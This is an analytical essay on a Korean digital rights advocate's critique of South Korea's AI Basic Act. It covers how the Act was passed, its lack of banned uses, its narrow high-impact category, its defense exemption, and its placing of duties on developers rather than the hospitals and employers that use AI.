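# Chang Yeo-kyung's critique of South Korea's AI Basic Act

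## Who Chang is and how the Act was passed

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on artificial intelligence. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* counts it as the second such law in the world, after the European Union's. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. Its official title names two aims, developing AI and building trust in it, and most of the argument about the Act concerns the balance between them.

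Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, thinks the balance is badly wrong. Chang and the civil society groups that work with the institute object that the Act bans no uses of AI and that its list of closely regulated systems is too short. The Act binds the companies that make and sell AI, but not the hospitals and employers that use it on patients and job applicants. A company that neglects its safety duties is fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. The Act also exempts systems for defense and national security. Chang thinks it has these flaws because it was written for industry, under the lead of a ministry whose main job is promoting industry.

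### The institute and the chatbot complaint

The institute grew out of a movement much older than AI policy. In Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, an interview that the German political foundation published in June 2026, Chang begins in 1990, when a soldier, Yoon Seok-yang, revealed files on floppy disks showing that a military security agency was spying on civilians. A lawsuit against the state followed, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised that citizens have rights over their personal information. That same year, activists founded the Korean Progressive Network Center (Jinbonet), which ran network services for civil society groups and campaigned for privacy and data rights. By 2015 many of the activists felt that single campaigns could no longer keep up with the government's digital policy, and with Jinbonet's support they set up the Institute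 for Digital Rights to do research, policy work and public education.

The institute was drawn into AI by Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old female university student, which the start-up Scatter Lab released in December 2020. In *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The Rights of the 'Affected Person'"), an interview with Chang in a Korean health journal, Kim (김, 2026) reports that about 750,000 people used the chatbot within two weeks. Kim adds that Scatter Lab had built it from private conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk without proper permission, and that it produced abusive remarks about gay, disabled and Black people. The company suspended it after some twenty days.

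On 3 February 2021 Chang's institute, Jinbonet and three other groups took the case to the National Human Rights Commission, an independent state body whose recommendations are not binding. They wanted redress for the people whose messages Scatter Lab had used. According to Lee, in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they also asked the Commission to recommend impact assessments and audits of AI, an equality law that would cover discrimination by AI, and a right to refuse profiling and automated decisions. Some of these requests reappear almost unchanged in Chang's critique of the Act.

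The Commission dismissed the complaint on 30 July. Lee reported in *Human Rights Commission "Cannot Investigate Hate Speech* that it did so on the grounds that it could not investigate Lee Luda's hate speech because Lee Luda is not a person. The Commission also refused to look into whether state bodies, including itself, had failed in their duty to protect people, although it was considering the issue as a policy task. Chang told Kim that this was like reporting a faulty product to the consumer agency and hearing that the product was not human.

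The institute kept up the pressure, and the Commission responded by paying for research and, in 2022, issuing human rights guidelines for AI. Chang says in Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* that the institute contributed to the guidelines. By the time the Assembly had an AI bill before it, the Commission, which had turned the complaint away, was asking for some of the same things as the complainants.

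### What the Act contains

When the bill passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described it as having three parts: a system for steering AI policy, support for the AI industry, and a basis for trust in the more consequential kinds of AI. The first part gives a legal basis to an AI safety institute and a National AI Committee, which the president chairs. It also requires the ministry to draw up a national AI plan every three years. The second part lets the government support research, technical standards, training data, data centers, start-ups and the training of specialists. The Act also allows the government to publish ethical principles and to help companies seeking voluntary certification.

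The duties come under the third heading. The law firm Shin & Kim's summary of the new law, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), sets them out article by article. They apply to "AI business operators", meaning those who develop AI or offer products and services built on it.

- Operators must tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must label what generative AI produces, deepfakes included.
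- Operators of very large systems, above a threshold of computing power that the government sets by decree, must identify and reduce risks and report the results to the ministry.
- Operators of high-impact AI must have a plan for managing risk, a way of explaining the system's results, measures to protect users, human oversight, and documents to show for it.

High-impact AI is the category that matters most to Chang's critique. It covers systems that can seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights, but only in the areas that the Act lists. Operators of these systems must "make efforts" to have the effect on people's basic rights assessed before use. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can investigate and issue a corrective order to stop or repair the violation. Fines go up to 30 million won. The Assembly left much of the detail, including the exact limits of the high-impact category,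 to an enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in a statute.

### Two Assemblies and nineteen bills

The first bill to advance was a merged text that a subcommittee of the Assembly's science and ICT committee passed on 14 February 2023. Under its principle of "permit first, regulate later", companies could bring AI products to market by default, and the state would restrict them only afterwards. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites the subcommittee's minutes as evidence that its members hardly debated the main questions. Civil society groups asked the full committee not to take the bill up. In August 2023 the Human Rights Commission recommended that the Assembly drop the "permit first" principle and add human rights impact assessments.

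The ministry agreed to drop the principle but did not take up the demand for stronger duties on companies. According to the same joint report, it told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" the opposing views. It then pressed for a vote, citing the upcoming AI summit in Seoul, but the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

Lawmakers began introducing new bills as soon as the next Assembly opened. Jung Jeom-sik's bill, which every member of the ruling People Power Party signed, was the closest to a government bill. The civil society groups spent the summer writing their own bill. Chang recalls that when they were ready to introduce it in August, 19 bills had already been submitted, mostly by members of the reviewing subcommittee, and they differed by only a few clauses.

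Chang seems to have misremembered the number of bills. Four groups, including Chang's institute, counted 11 pending bills in the clause-by-clause opinion they sent the Assembly on 31 October (Minbyun 민변 디지털정보위원회, *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서*, 2024). Most of the bills used similar wording on high-risk AI, which supports Chang's account. But Kwon Chil-seung's bill provided for bans on some kinds of AI, and Hwang Hee's gave users of high-risk systems a right to an explanation and a right to object or refuse. The legislators who merged the bills therefore had versions of two of the groups' main demands, drafted by their own colleagues. They left out the bans and the right to object or refuse, and kept the explanation only as a basic principle, with no clear procedure for obtaining one.

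The committee held a public hearing on 24 September 2024. The subcommittee then met twice on the bills and merged 19 of them: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides. The full committee approved the merged bill unanimously on 26 November, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

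No sponsor introduced the groups' own bill in the ordinary way. They filed it on 3 December as a legislative petition, which Democratic Party member Kim Nam-geun presented. The committee had finished its work by then, and the joint report describes the petition as a stepping stone for later amendments.

That same day, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, its judiciary committee cleared the AI bill on the 17th, and the full Assembly passed it on the 26th. Chang sees the bill's passage during this political fight as evidence of how much lobbying power the groups were up against. The dates support a more modest reading. Both parties had agreed on the bill a week before martial law, so the crisis did not produce the consensus, though it probably made it harder to draw public attention to the bill.

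Oh Byoung-il, the president of Jinbonet, went further in an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups. Oh wrote that no lawmaker fought to protect citizens from the risks of AI, which is slightly too strong. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes Kim Yong-min, a Democratic Party member, challenging the minister over the exemption for defense systems, though the exemption stayed in. Oh also wrote that the groups wanted an AI law soon, because companies and public bodies were already using AI systems without any rules.

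### What the critics gained

The joint report concedes a good deal. Measured against the bill of the government and ruling party, it finds these improvements in the final text:

- "Permit first, regulate later" is absent.
- The Act adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system and defines "affected persons".
- Its basic principles entitle affected persons to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI decision, as far as that is technically and reasonably possible.
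- High-impact AI now includes the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school.
- Affected persons and others with a stake can report violations and file complaints.
- The ministry can investigate breaches and issue corrective orders.
- The rules on disclosing and labelling generative AI are stricter.
- Operators of high-impact AI have at least a weak duty to attempt an impact assessment.

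Several of these correspond almost point by point to the October opinion. The four groups had asked for the OECD definition and had complained that education was missing from the high-risk list. They had also objected that two of the 11 bills still contained "permit first, regulate later". Only one bill, Lee Hun-ki's, included impact assessment, and it too required only an effort to carry one out; the groups wanted it to be compulsory. The power to investigate was added so late that Park Jun-tae, a People Power Party member of the judiciary committee, protested that it had not been in the original text.

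This does not prove that the groups caused the changes, and the Human Rights Commission had also pushed for some of them. But industry had no obvious reason to want a ministry with powers of investigation, and an Assembly that listened only to companies would probably not have added those powers.

Chang gives a shorter list in the interview with Kim. The groups "barely" got the permit-first clause removed, the Act included impact assessment without the words "human rights" in its title, and its definitions included the affected person. Chang puts particular weight on the last change, even though the Act attaches no specific protection to the term.

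For example, a global company builds a general-purpose AI model, a Korean company such as KT buys it and adapts it for the local market, and a hospital uses the result. The Act calls the hospital a "user". The patient, whose operation or place in the queue for a bed may depend on the system, has no position in that chain. Under the law of damages, the patient would count only as a victim, after the harm, and would then have to prove what caused it. The term "affected person" covers the patient before anything has gone wrong. Chang would give affected persons the right to know that the system is in use, to hear an explanation and object, to take part in the impact assessment, and to refuse. Chang admits that the right to refuse is unfinished, since it is hard to say what one person's refusal should mean in a system that works on large numbers of people together.

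This idea is central to what the institute calls a human rights-based approach to AI, which is also the title of a work it published in November 2025 (인공지능에 대한 인권기반접근). Chang traces the approach to the international rules on business and human rights, which grew out of efforts to hold multinational companies responsible. Under these rules, a company must look for risks and act on them before harm occurs, and provide a remedy if it does.

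### Whose critique it is

The joint report, which Jinbonet and the institute published on 15 February 2025, makes the fullest case against the Act. Its five authors are Chang, Oh, a second Jinbonet activist, an official of a teachers' union and the chair of a cooperative. The chapter on the Act is unsigned and presents its seven objections as those of civil society, so a reader can take them as a position Chang shares but not as Chang's words. The same caution applies to *시민사회, 21대 대통령선거 디지털·AI 시대 민주주의 정책 요구* (People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, 참여연대, 2025), a list of demands that 30 groups put to the presidential candidates that April. Chang was the institute's press contact for it.

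Chang speaks directly in the interviews. Kim's took place on 5 January 2026, seventeen days before the Act came into force, and the Böll foundation's followed in June. Both interviewers are sympathetic, and neither challenges Chang with the ministry's arguments.

The emphasis also changed between the report and the interviews. The report's first objection is that the Act bans nothing. When asked about companies' responsibility in January 2026, Chang said the Act's biggest fault was that hospitals and employers that use AI on other people escape responsibility. This is not among the report's seven objections, because it rests on the ministry's draft rules for carrying out the Act, which came after the report. The four groups had already seen the difficulty in October 2024, though, when they asked whether a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI was an operator or a user.

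## Banned uses, the high-impact list and the defense exemption

### Banned uses

No article of the Act forbids any use of AI. So far as this law goes, a company can build and sell whatever system it likes, and the most it takes on is a set of duties. The EU AI Act, by contrast, has a list of things that nobody may do. Its Article 5, as the EU adopted it in 2024, prohibits:

- manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause serious harm
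- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- scraping faces in bulk from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring people's emotions at work or at school
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer such things as race, politics or sexual orientation
- identifying people by their faces in public places, in real time, for the police

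Some of these bans have exceptions. An employer may infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live face recognition to look for a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime.

Oh Byung-il compared the two laws when the ministry published its draft enforcement decree in November 2025. Sangeun Lee (2025) reports in *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* that Oh named face recognition in public, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and emotion recognition at work and school as things the EU bans outright, and noted that the Korean Act has no prohibitions. Oh is right about the Korean Act but slightly overstates the EU bans, which have exceptions.

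The government had two replies, which Chang and colleagues record in the joint report. It argued that no country outside the EU had banned particular AI systems, and that bans could hold back industry. In December 2024 the claim about other countries was close to true, at least for general AI laws. (Narrower bans existed. San Francisco, for example, stopped its own departments from using face recognition in 2019.)

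That claim is no longer true. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) lists Peru among the countries that have passed or drafted general AI laws. Peru's implementing regulation took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day as the Korean Act, and prohibits a number of uses, including mass surveillance without a legal basis. Texas has also banned social scoring by government bodies since the start of 2026.

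The argument about industry is harder to check, because the government did not say which products a ban would keep off the market. A Korean company that sells in Europe has to obey Article 5 there anyway, so a Korean ban would affect only its sales at home. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who also holds a position at the presidential council on AI strategy, offers a better argument against copying Europe. Park, who advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021, argues that general AI rules overlap with the laws that already govern each sector and apply the wrong standard in many of them, such as fairness rules for a system whose main danger is physical. That problem comes from duties that have to fit every sector at once, so it applies much less to a short list of forbidden practices.

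The Act has moved no closer to a ban since it passed. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's article headings for the version of 20 January 2026 (KLRI, 2026) include three articles with inserted numbers, one on help with the cost of using AI products and two on research institutes. Ahn (안, 2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine more amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Of the bills Ahn describes, one by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party comes closest to a restriction. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that endanger national security or public safety, but it would not forbid any use.

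### What counts as high-impact

Without bans, the high-impact category has to carry nearly all of the Act's protection against harmful uses. A significant impact on people is not enough to put a system there, since someone must also use it in a listed area. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, gives ten areas in Article 2:

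- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric information in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments"
- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service or what they must pay
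- the assessment of pupils

The government can add other areas by decree.

The joint report names seven uses that this list leaves unclear: biometrics outside criminal investigation, the use of state powers such as investigation and prosecution, emotion recognition, decisions by courts and the executive, the running of communications networks, attempts to influence elections, and AI that affects product safety. The complaint is based on a comparison with the EU's list of high-risk systems, which explicitly covers emotion recognition, courts and elections.

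The ministry could have settled these questions in the decree, but its draft added no areas. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) said the draft put promotion first and kept rules to the minimum necessary. The Human Rights Commission asked for improvements in December, but the ministry gave its substantive answers in a guideline on how to recognise high-impact AI, issued on the day the Act took effect. All the systems in Park's summary of the final guideline fall within the original ten areas. The following results come from applying that summary to the joint report's seven uses.

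| Use the joint report calls unclear | Nearest area in Article 2 | Position under the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics outside criminal investigation | Biometrics in investigations and arrests | Outside, unless another area applies |
| Investigation, prosecution and similar powers | Biometrics in investigations and arrests | Certain biometric uses only |
| Emotion recognition | None by name | Outside, unless it forms part of a covered system, such as fully automated hiring |
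| Decisions by courts and the executive | Decisions by public bodies | Only eligibility, ranking and costs in certain fully automated services |
| Communications networks | None | Outside |
| Elections and voting | None | Outside |
| Product safety | Medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport | Only the highest-risk medical devices, certain nuclear facilities, and certain vehicles and transport equipment |

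The guideline settled most of the seven, mainly by leaving them out. It also narrowed the areas the Act lists. Hiring, electricity and water supply count only when fully automated, though loan reviews and school tests don't have to be. Park concludes that systems with a human in the loop largely dropped out of the category. The ministry said that few uses qualify at present apart from cars at "Level 4" and above, which drive themselves without a person ready to take over. It described the rules as aimed at future risks.

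Article 2 does not mention full automation. Full automation is also a poor test of whether a system can hurt someone, as a case in the joint report's chapter on welfare shows. Serbia built a register that used government databases to profile welfare claimants, and social workers had to review the entries. When one woman's daughter died suddenly, the woman received donations of about 170 euros towards the funeral. The system treated the money as regular income, and she lost her benefits. Because a person was involved throughout, a Korean copy of the register would seem to fall outside the guideline.

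The test may apply to almost nothing in Korean public administration. According to the joint report, a public body can leave an official decision wholly to a machine only where the body has no discretion and another statute provides for automation. In late 2024 just one statute did so, for accepting declarations of imported food. The guideline's idea of a fully automated service may be wider than that legal category, but probably not by much.

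Hiring raises the same difficulty. Chang told Heinrich Böll Stiftung that employers make decisions based on results, such as a "level 2 rating", that neither they nor the applicants can explain. As long as a recruiter approves the result, the process isn't fully automated.

### Industry's complaint

Companies also criticised this definition, but for hindering industry. Five days after the Act passed, the research arm of the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper whose title called the Act a promotion law that blocks industry. Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* summarises the argument that "significant impact" has no specific standard, so a company in the early stages of development cannot tell whether the rules will apply.

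By March 2025 the worry had grown, and Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"* reported that critics feared the Act could reach every company developing AI-related technology. Sixty-five experts had formed a committee to study amendments. A senior ministry official replied that the government had chosen to pass the law first and fix it later by amendment or decree. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American think tank, argued that an even more basic term, "AI system", was too broad and should cover only systems that raise new governance problems.

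The high-impact category, as the Assembly passed it, is both too narrow and too wide, so both sides had a point. Its ten areas are vaguely worded and leave gaps between them. For example, a start-up that scores prospective tenants for landlords is evaluating people, and a bad score can keep someone from getting a home. But the Act mentions only employment and loans, after the words "such as", so neither the start-up nor a rejected tenant can tell from the text whether tenant scoring counts. Meanwhile, a company that sells software for swaying voters can be fairly sure that it falls outside all ten areas, however much harm it does.

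But industry and the critics want opposite remedies, and the guideline mostly follows industry's. Going by Park's summary, the ministry treated hiring and loans as the whole of that area, which would leave out the tenant scores. The decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with the laws of their own sectors. After January 2026, the complaint that the category covers too much has very little basis, and the critics' complaint is stronger than when they made it. Industry can still object that the arrangement is fragile, because the narrow reading is in a guideline that a later minister could widen without asking the Assembly.

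### AI that manages workers

A specific bill has been proposed to address one gap, the use of AI on workers after they are hired. In August 2025 Hyundai Steel deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, and critics called them a means of watching the workers. Sangeun Lee reports that the dogs would probably not count as high-impact, because the draft rules generally left out surveillance technology that poses no direct danger to life or physical safety. That seems inconsistent with the Act, whose definition of high-impact AI covers basic rights as well as life and safety.

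In the summer of 2026, Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other legislators proposed a bill in response to the wider use of AI in managing staff. The bill, one of the nine that Ahn counted, would expand the high-impact list to include AI that significantly affects decisions about job placement, task allocation and personnel management. It covers people who provide labour as well as formal employees, which could matter to delivery riders and others who get their work through an app. In early August all nine bills were at an early stage, either out for public notice or before the science and ICT committee.

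The bill might not cover the dogs, because filming alone is not a decision about anyone's job. The new area would apply only if the footage were used in such a decision. The ministry could also interpret the new area as covering only fully automated decisions, as it did with hiring. Adding to the high-impact list would help workers only if the test of "significant impact" were also loosened.

### The airport immigration records

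The best Korean case for testing the high-impact list predates the Act. The Ministry of Justice planned to install AI in airport immigration areas to recognise passengers' faces and movements in real time and track behaviour defined as abnormal. In the Böll interview, Chang describes how several contractors competing for the work trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records, including face images and nationalities. They tested how error rates varied with nationality and biometric features. The joint report adds that the people in the records had not consented.

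Public criticism stopped the project, but the companies had already done the training. The campaigners filed a constitutional complaint, petitioned the Personal Information Protection Commission, applied for mediation and asked for an audit. The state would not confirm whether the complainants' records were in the dataset, so they struggled to show that they were victims. In early 2026 the Constitutional Court dismissed the case because the project was over. According to Chang, the companies had meanwhile obtained intellectual property rights and publicised exports of the technology to the United States as a success.

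The Act would almost certainly have made no difference to the training. Its high-impact duties begin when an operator provides a system, and they require at most an overview of the training data. The Personal Information Protection Act governs whether a developer had any right to the data. Chang says that law's protection is weakening too, because proposals under discussion would let developers use personal data without consent if the Commission approves.

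The finished system is harder to classify. Immigration control isn't criminal investigation, so the biometric area would not apply unless officers used the system to make arrests. The area for decisions by public bodies seems more likely to apply, since deciding whether to let someone into the country affects the public, and the Act gives checking who qualifies as an example. I think a lawyer could make a respectable case that the system was high-impact under the text the Assembly passed. But the case probably fails under the guideline, because a system that picks out a passenger for an officer to question isn't fully automated.

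A European-style ban would not have stopped the project either. The EU's ban on live face recognition applies to publicly accessible places, and the recitals to the EU AI Act exclude border control from these. The EU does treat migration and border control as a high-risk area, so Korea's short high-impact list matters more here than the missing bans.

### Defense and national security

Article 4 fully exempts AI developed or used solely for national defense or security, as specified by presidential decree, according to a summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan. Because of the word "solely", the Act should still cover a face recognition system that the police share with the intelligence service, as well as an immigration system like the one above. But the executive writes the decree that specifies which systems are exempt, so the government has a large say in how broad its own exemption is.

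The joint report calls the exemption a new toxic provision and says the National Intelligence Service asked for it. It objects because the exemption benefits an intelligence service with a long history of human rights violations and political interference, and a military that had just taken part in the martial law of December 2024. The report proposes that the Act cover defense and security AI like any other AI, and that the Assembly pass special laws where these systems need different treatment.

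The government and the Assembly replied that separate legislation should regulate such systems. The EU AI Act's similar exemption gives them only limited support, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, whereas the National Assembly is free to legislate on Korea's own army and intelligence service. A more practical defense is that the Act is poorly suited to these bodies. It would have the science ministry inspect an intelligence service's systems, and such an inspection would probably not go very far.

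That is a good reason for a special law, but it doesn't explain why the exemption had to come first. The joint report proposed keeping the general duties in force until the Assembly replaced them, whereas the Act leaves exempt systems without any general AI law until a new one is in place. The joint report warned that nobody knew when that would be.

The promise was still unfulfilled in the autumn of 2026. Park Jong-jin (박, 2026) reports in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다* that the presidential council on AI strategy said in September that it would support the early passage of a defense AI law. On 7 October, the newspaper Financial News reported that the Defense Ministry meant to have the law enacted within the year. On 6 November, more than nine months after the Act took effect, the government set out a framework for AI legislation in which, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun,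 defense and security still appeared as gaps for separate laws to fill.

The purpose of the new law is also somewhat unclear. Oh Dong-ryong (오, 2026), in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*, describes it as part of a Defense Ministry programme to make AI a core force on the future battlefield, alongside data, infrastructure and home-grown models. The ministry does mention trust, but the critics wanted a law to restrain the military's use of AI, and the ministry preparing this one wants to use AI itself.

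## Who owes duties, who is protected and what a breach costs

Chang's main criticism of the Act is that its duties do not extend to the organizations that use AI systems to judge people. In the interview with Kim, Chang describes a chain that runs from a global developer through KT and a hospital to a patient. Chang says the law binds the developer and KT but not the hospital, so a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis cannot demand an explanation from the hospital.

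### The global developer

The global company is a developer, as are Naver and OpenAI, according to Shin & Kim. The Act's other kind of operator builds on a developer's AI. Shin & Kim's example is Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service. A company can be both kinds of operator.

Article 33 requires every operator to check whether its AI is high-impact, and the operator may ask the ministry to confirm the result. This check is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which can write advertisements for one customer and rank patients for another. Park points out that the ministry's guidelines don't make clear whether the high-impact rules cover such models.

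Article 32 adds a safety duty for the largest systems. According to Digital Today, it applies only to systems that meet all three of the decree's conditions: at least 10^26 computing operations in training, state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on people's basic rights. Operators of these systems must reduce and report risks, and monitor and respond to accidents. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" at a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations.

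Park wrote in 2026 that no Korean model had reached the Korean threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates that two American models exceed it, Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. Park also thinks the measure is dated, because much of models' ability now comes from computation at the time of use. ITIF objects to compute thresholds altogether, arguing that they give companies more paperwork without making them more accountable.

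Chang and colleagues make a different complaint in their joint report, that general-purpose developers do not have to disclose their training data, which could bring the Act into conflict with data protection and copyright. The complaint is accurate. The safety results go to the ministry, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) notes that this is not strictly a transparency duty towards end users. Operators of high-impact AI must prepare an overview of their training data, but only as far as technically feasible. In the EU, general-purpose developers have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, though they got more time for models already on the market.

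Chang's argument for record-keeping draws on the case of Lee Luda, Scatter Lab's chatbot. When the Personal Information Protection Commission asked the company how many children under 14 were in its data, it answered that it did not know because it had kept no record. The decree now requires operators of high-impact AI to keep their safety documents for five years. But a chatbot for casual conversation is not on the high-impact list, so a company launching Lee Luda today would owe its users a notice and a label, but the Act would not require it to record how many children were in its data.

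### The Korean supplier

KT's duties depend on whether the hospital's system is high-impact. It may well not be, since the guideline covers only health services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene and medical devices in the highest risk class. If the system qualifies, KT owes the full set of duties in Article 34, from risk management to human oversight. Shin & Kim add that KT must post the main points of its plans at its premises or on its website, with the name and contact details of the person overseeing the system. KT may leave out trade secrets.

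Under the guideline, the developer prepares the grounds for the system's results and the overview of training data, while a supplier like KT writes and carries out the explanation plan.

KT must also give advance notice that its product runs on high-impact or generative AI. Article 31 entitles the "user" to this notice, and the decree allows it to appear in a contract, a manual or the terms of use. KT could therefore meet the duty through its contract with the hospital, a document the patient will never see.

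### The hospital

The Act defines a user as whoever receives an AI product or service. It doesn't mention hospitals or employers, but they could easily fall under its definition of the second kind of operator, a business that provides products or services "by use of" a developer's AI. Park says readers had taken this second kind to mean what the EU calls a deployer, an organisation that uses AI in its own work.

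The ministry's guideline instead based the definition of an operator on the word "provides". A business is an operator if it supplies others with a product or service that performs AI functions, but not if it uses AI internally or supplies only what the AI produced. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients supplies a diagnosis, so it counts as a user.

According to Park, the ministry chose this reading because it feared burdening every industry. In Chang's more critical account, the ministry reasoned that the user "only took the technology and used it". The fear has some basis, since almost any business can now use AI. But the heavy duties apply only to high-impact systems, a category the ministry had already narrowed, so most businesses would at most have had to provide notices and labels.

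Park works through a hiring case to show what the guideline does to responsibility.

| | EU AI Act | Korean Act under the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Company that develops hiring software | Provider, with full duties | Operator, with full duties |
| Start-up that resells it unchanged | Distributor, with light duties | Operator, with many of the same duties |
| Employer that screens applicants with it | Deployer, with duties of its own | User, whom the Act protects |
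| Job applicant | Affected person, whom the law protects | Affected person, with almost no protection |

Park agrees with Chang here, despite opposing general AI laws of this kind. Park draws a comparison with environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product may harm, including people who didn't buy it. A hospital can protect itself through its contract with KT, yet under the guideline, operators should make efforts to compensate all users after an incident, including hospitals. Park considers this excessive.

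The ministry moved duties from hospitals to developers and suppliers, and overloaded them. They now have to monitor the system while the hospital is using it, collect feedback, check it regularly and provide training, although they usually have no contact with patients and little control over what the hospital does. A developer that posts its model on a public site such as Hugging Face may not know who is using it. Resellers, which are often start-ups, have far more duties than distributors in the EU, which mainly check that a product has its conformity mark and keep non-compliant products off the market.

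CCIA (2025), an American trade association of technology companies, had instead asked for the decree to separate developers' duties from deployers' and to define the user as the person who finally receives the service. CCIA had an interest in this, since clearer duties for deployers would mean fewer for developers.

In Chang's hiring example, applicants ask a public institution why it rejected them, and it replies that a system it bought from another company gave them a grade B. The AI Basic Act does not require the institution to give a better answer. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, an employer that relies on a high-risk hiring system must tell applicants that it is using the system, have someone competent oversee it, and, on request, explain its part in an adverse decision.

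But Chang goes too far in saying that all EU deployers owe patients an explanation. The EU's right to an explanation covers listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices. A European whose scan is misread might therefore have no claim under it. These rules were not due to apply until August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

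Korean patients and applicants also have some rights outside the Act. Under Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, people can refuse or demand an explanation of a decision that a fully automated system made using their data, if the decision significantly affects their rights. An employer or hospital can owe them that explanation directly. Chang's criticism is therefore right about the AI Basic Act but too broad as a description of Korean law.

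This right no longer applies once a person takes a real part in the decision. Chang sees the same weakness in European data protection law and cites workers' lawsuits against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, in which the stronger protection applied only to fully automated decisions. The EU's later directive on platform work dropped the word "fully" and gave workers' representatives rights to information. Chang wants similar special laws for health and labour in Korea.

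Like Chang, Park prefers laws for each sector, but Chang wants them because the Act does so little, while Park would use them to replace some of the Act's duties. Both think the Act should protect affected persons, and the presidential council on AI strategy has told the ministry to amend the Act to do so. The council also wants a clearer division of duties among developers, distributors and deployers. Park is a member of the council, which modelled this part of its plan on an earlier draft by Park, so its support is not independent. The ministry has set up a task force, but Park is unsure how much of the plan will get into the ministry's bill.

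Hospitals can't be entirely sure of their exemption until the Act changes, because the guideline does not bind the courts and Park thinks both the wording and the purpose of the Act support treating deployers as operators.

### The patient

The patient is an "affected person", a term defined in Article 2. Article 3 sets out the principle that affected persons should receive an explanation, and they also have a right to complain. Chang told Heinrich Böll Stiftung that the law does not specify how anyone can obtain that explanation or challenge the decision. The joint report makes the same objection about remedies.

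A complaint to the ministry is a weak substitute. The ministry can investigate operators and order them to correct violations, but the hospital is not an operator under the ministry's guideline. The patient could expect at most an order against KT, which would leave the hospital's decision in place.

When the user is not the person the system directly affects, such as a patient, the guideline advises operators to consider affected people in their protection plans and to draw on their opinions every three or six months. Park objects that this advice has no basis in the statute. The advice also leaves patients relying on the goodwill of a company they have never dealt with.

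Kim Mi-jeong (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*, reports that Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and 11 other legislators proposed a bill on 2 September 2026 that would give people actual rights. Everyone could get an explanation of an AI decision, object to it and have it reviewed, and seek redress for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and could issue corrective orders.

That would supply much of the procedure Chang says is missing, and people could turn to a body other than the ministry. The bill covers AI in health care, finance and work, among other fields, but its sponsors present it as a special law on public services and citizens' rights. It is therefore uncertain whether a private employer would have to explain a rejection, which is one of the cases Chang cares about most.

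### The impact assessment

According to Park, the impact assessment is the only one of the Act's regulatory duties that protects affected persons rather than users. It is also the weakest, because Article 35 requires operators only to make an effort to carry one out, though any assessment must take account of vulnerable groups. An operator that makes no attempt faces neither a corrective order nor a fine. The only incentive is that public buyers must give priority to products that have had an assessment.

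The ministry's reading of "user" weakens the duty further. The EU assigns its version to certain deployers, including public bodies, because they know whom they will use the system on. In Korea the duty falls to KT, which, in Park's words, must "imagine potential use cases".

Chang objects to who runs the process. Chang told Kim that the ministry controls the budget and staff and gives the work to its own agencies, which shuts out the Human Rights Commission. The Commission had published its own assessment tool in May 2024, and the joint report criticizes the ministry for ignoring it. Chang accepts that the ministry is good at security and technical safety, but wants the Commission and the people affected to take part.

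Chang also said that the draft rules covered only discrimination and civil liberties such as privacy, leaving out social rights such as labour and health. Chang blamed this on the ministry's lack of experience with social rights. However, Article 35 refers to basic rights in general, and the Korean constitution includes rights at work and the protection of health, so the ministry could widen the assessment without going back to the Assembly.

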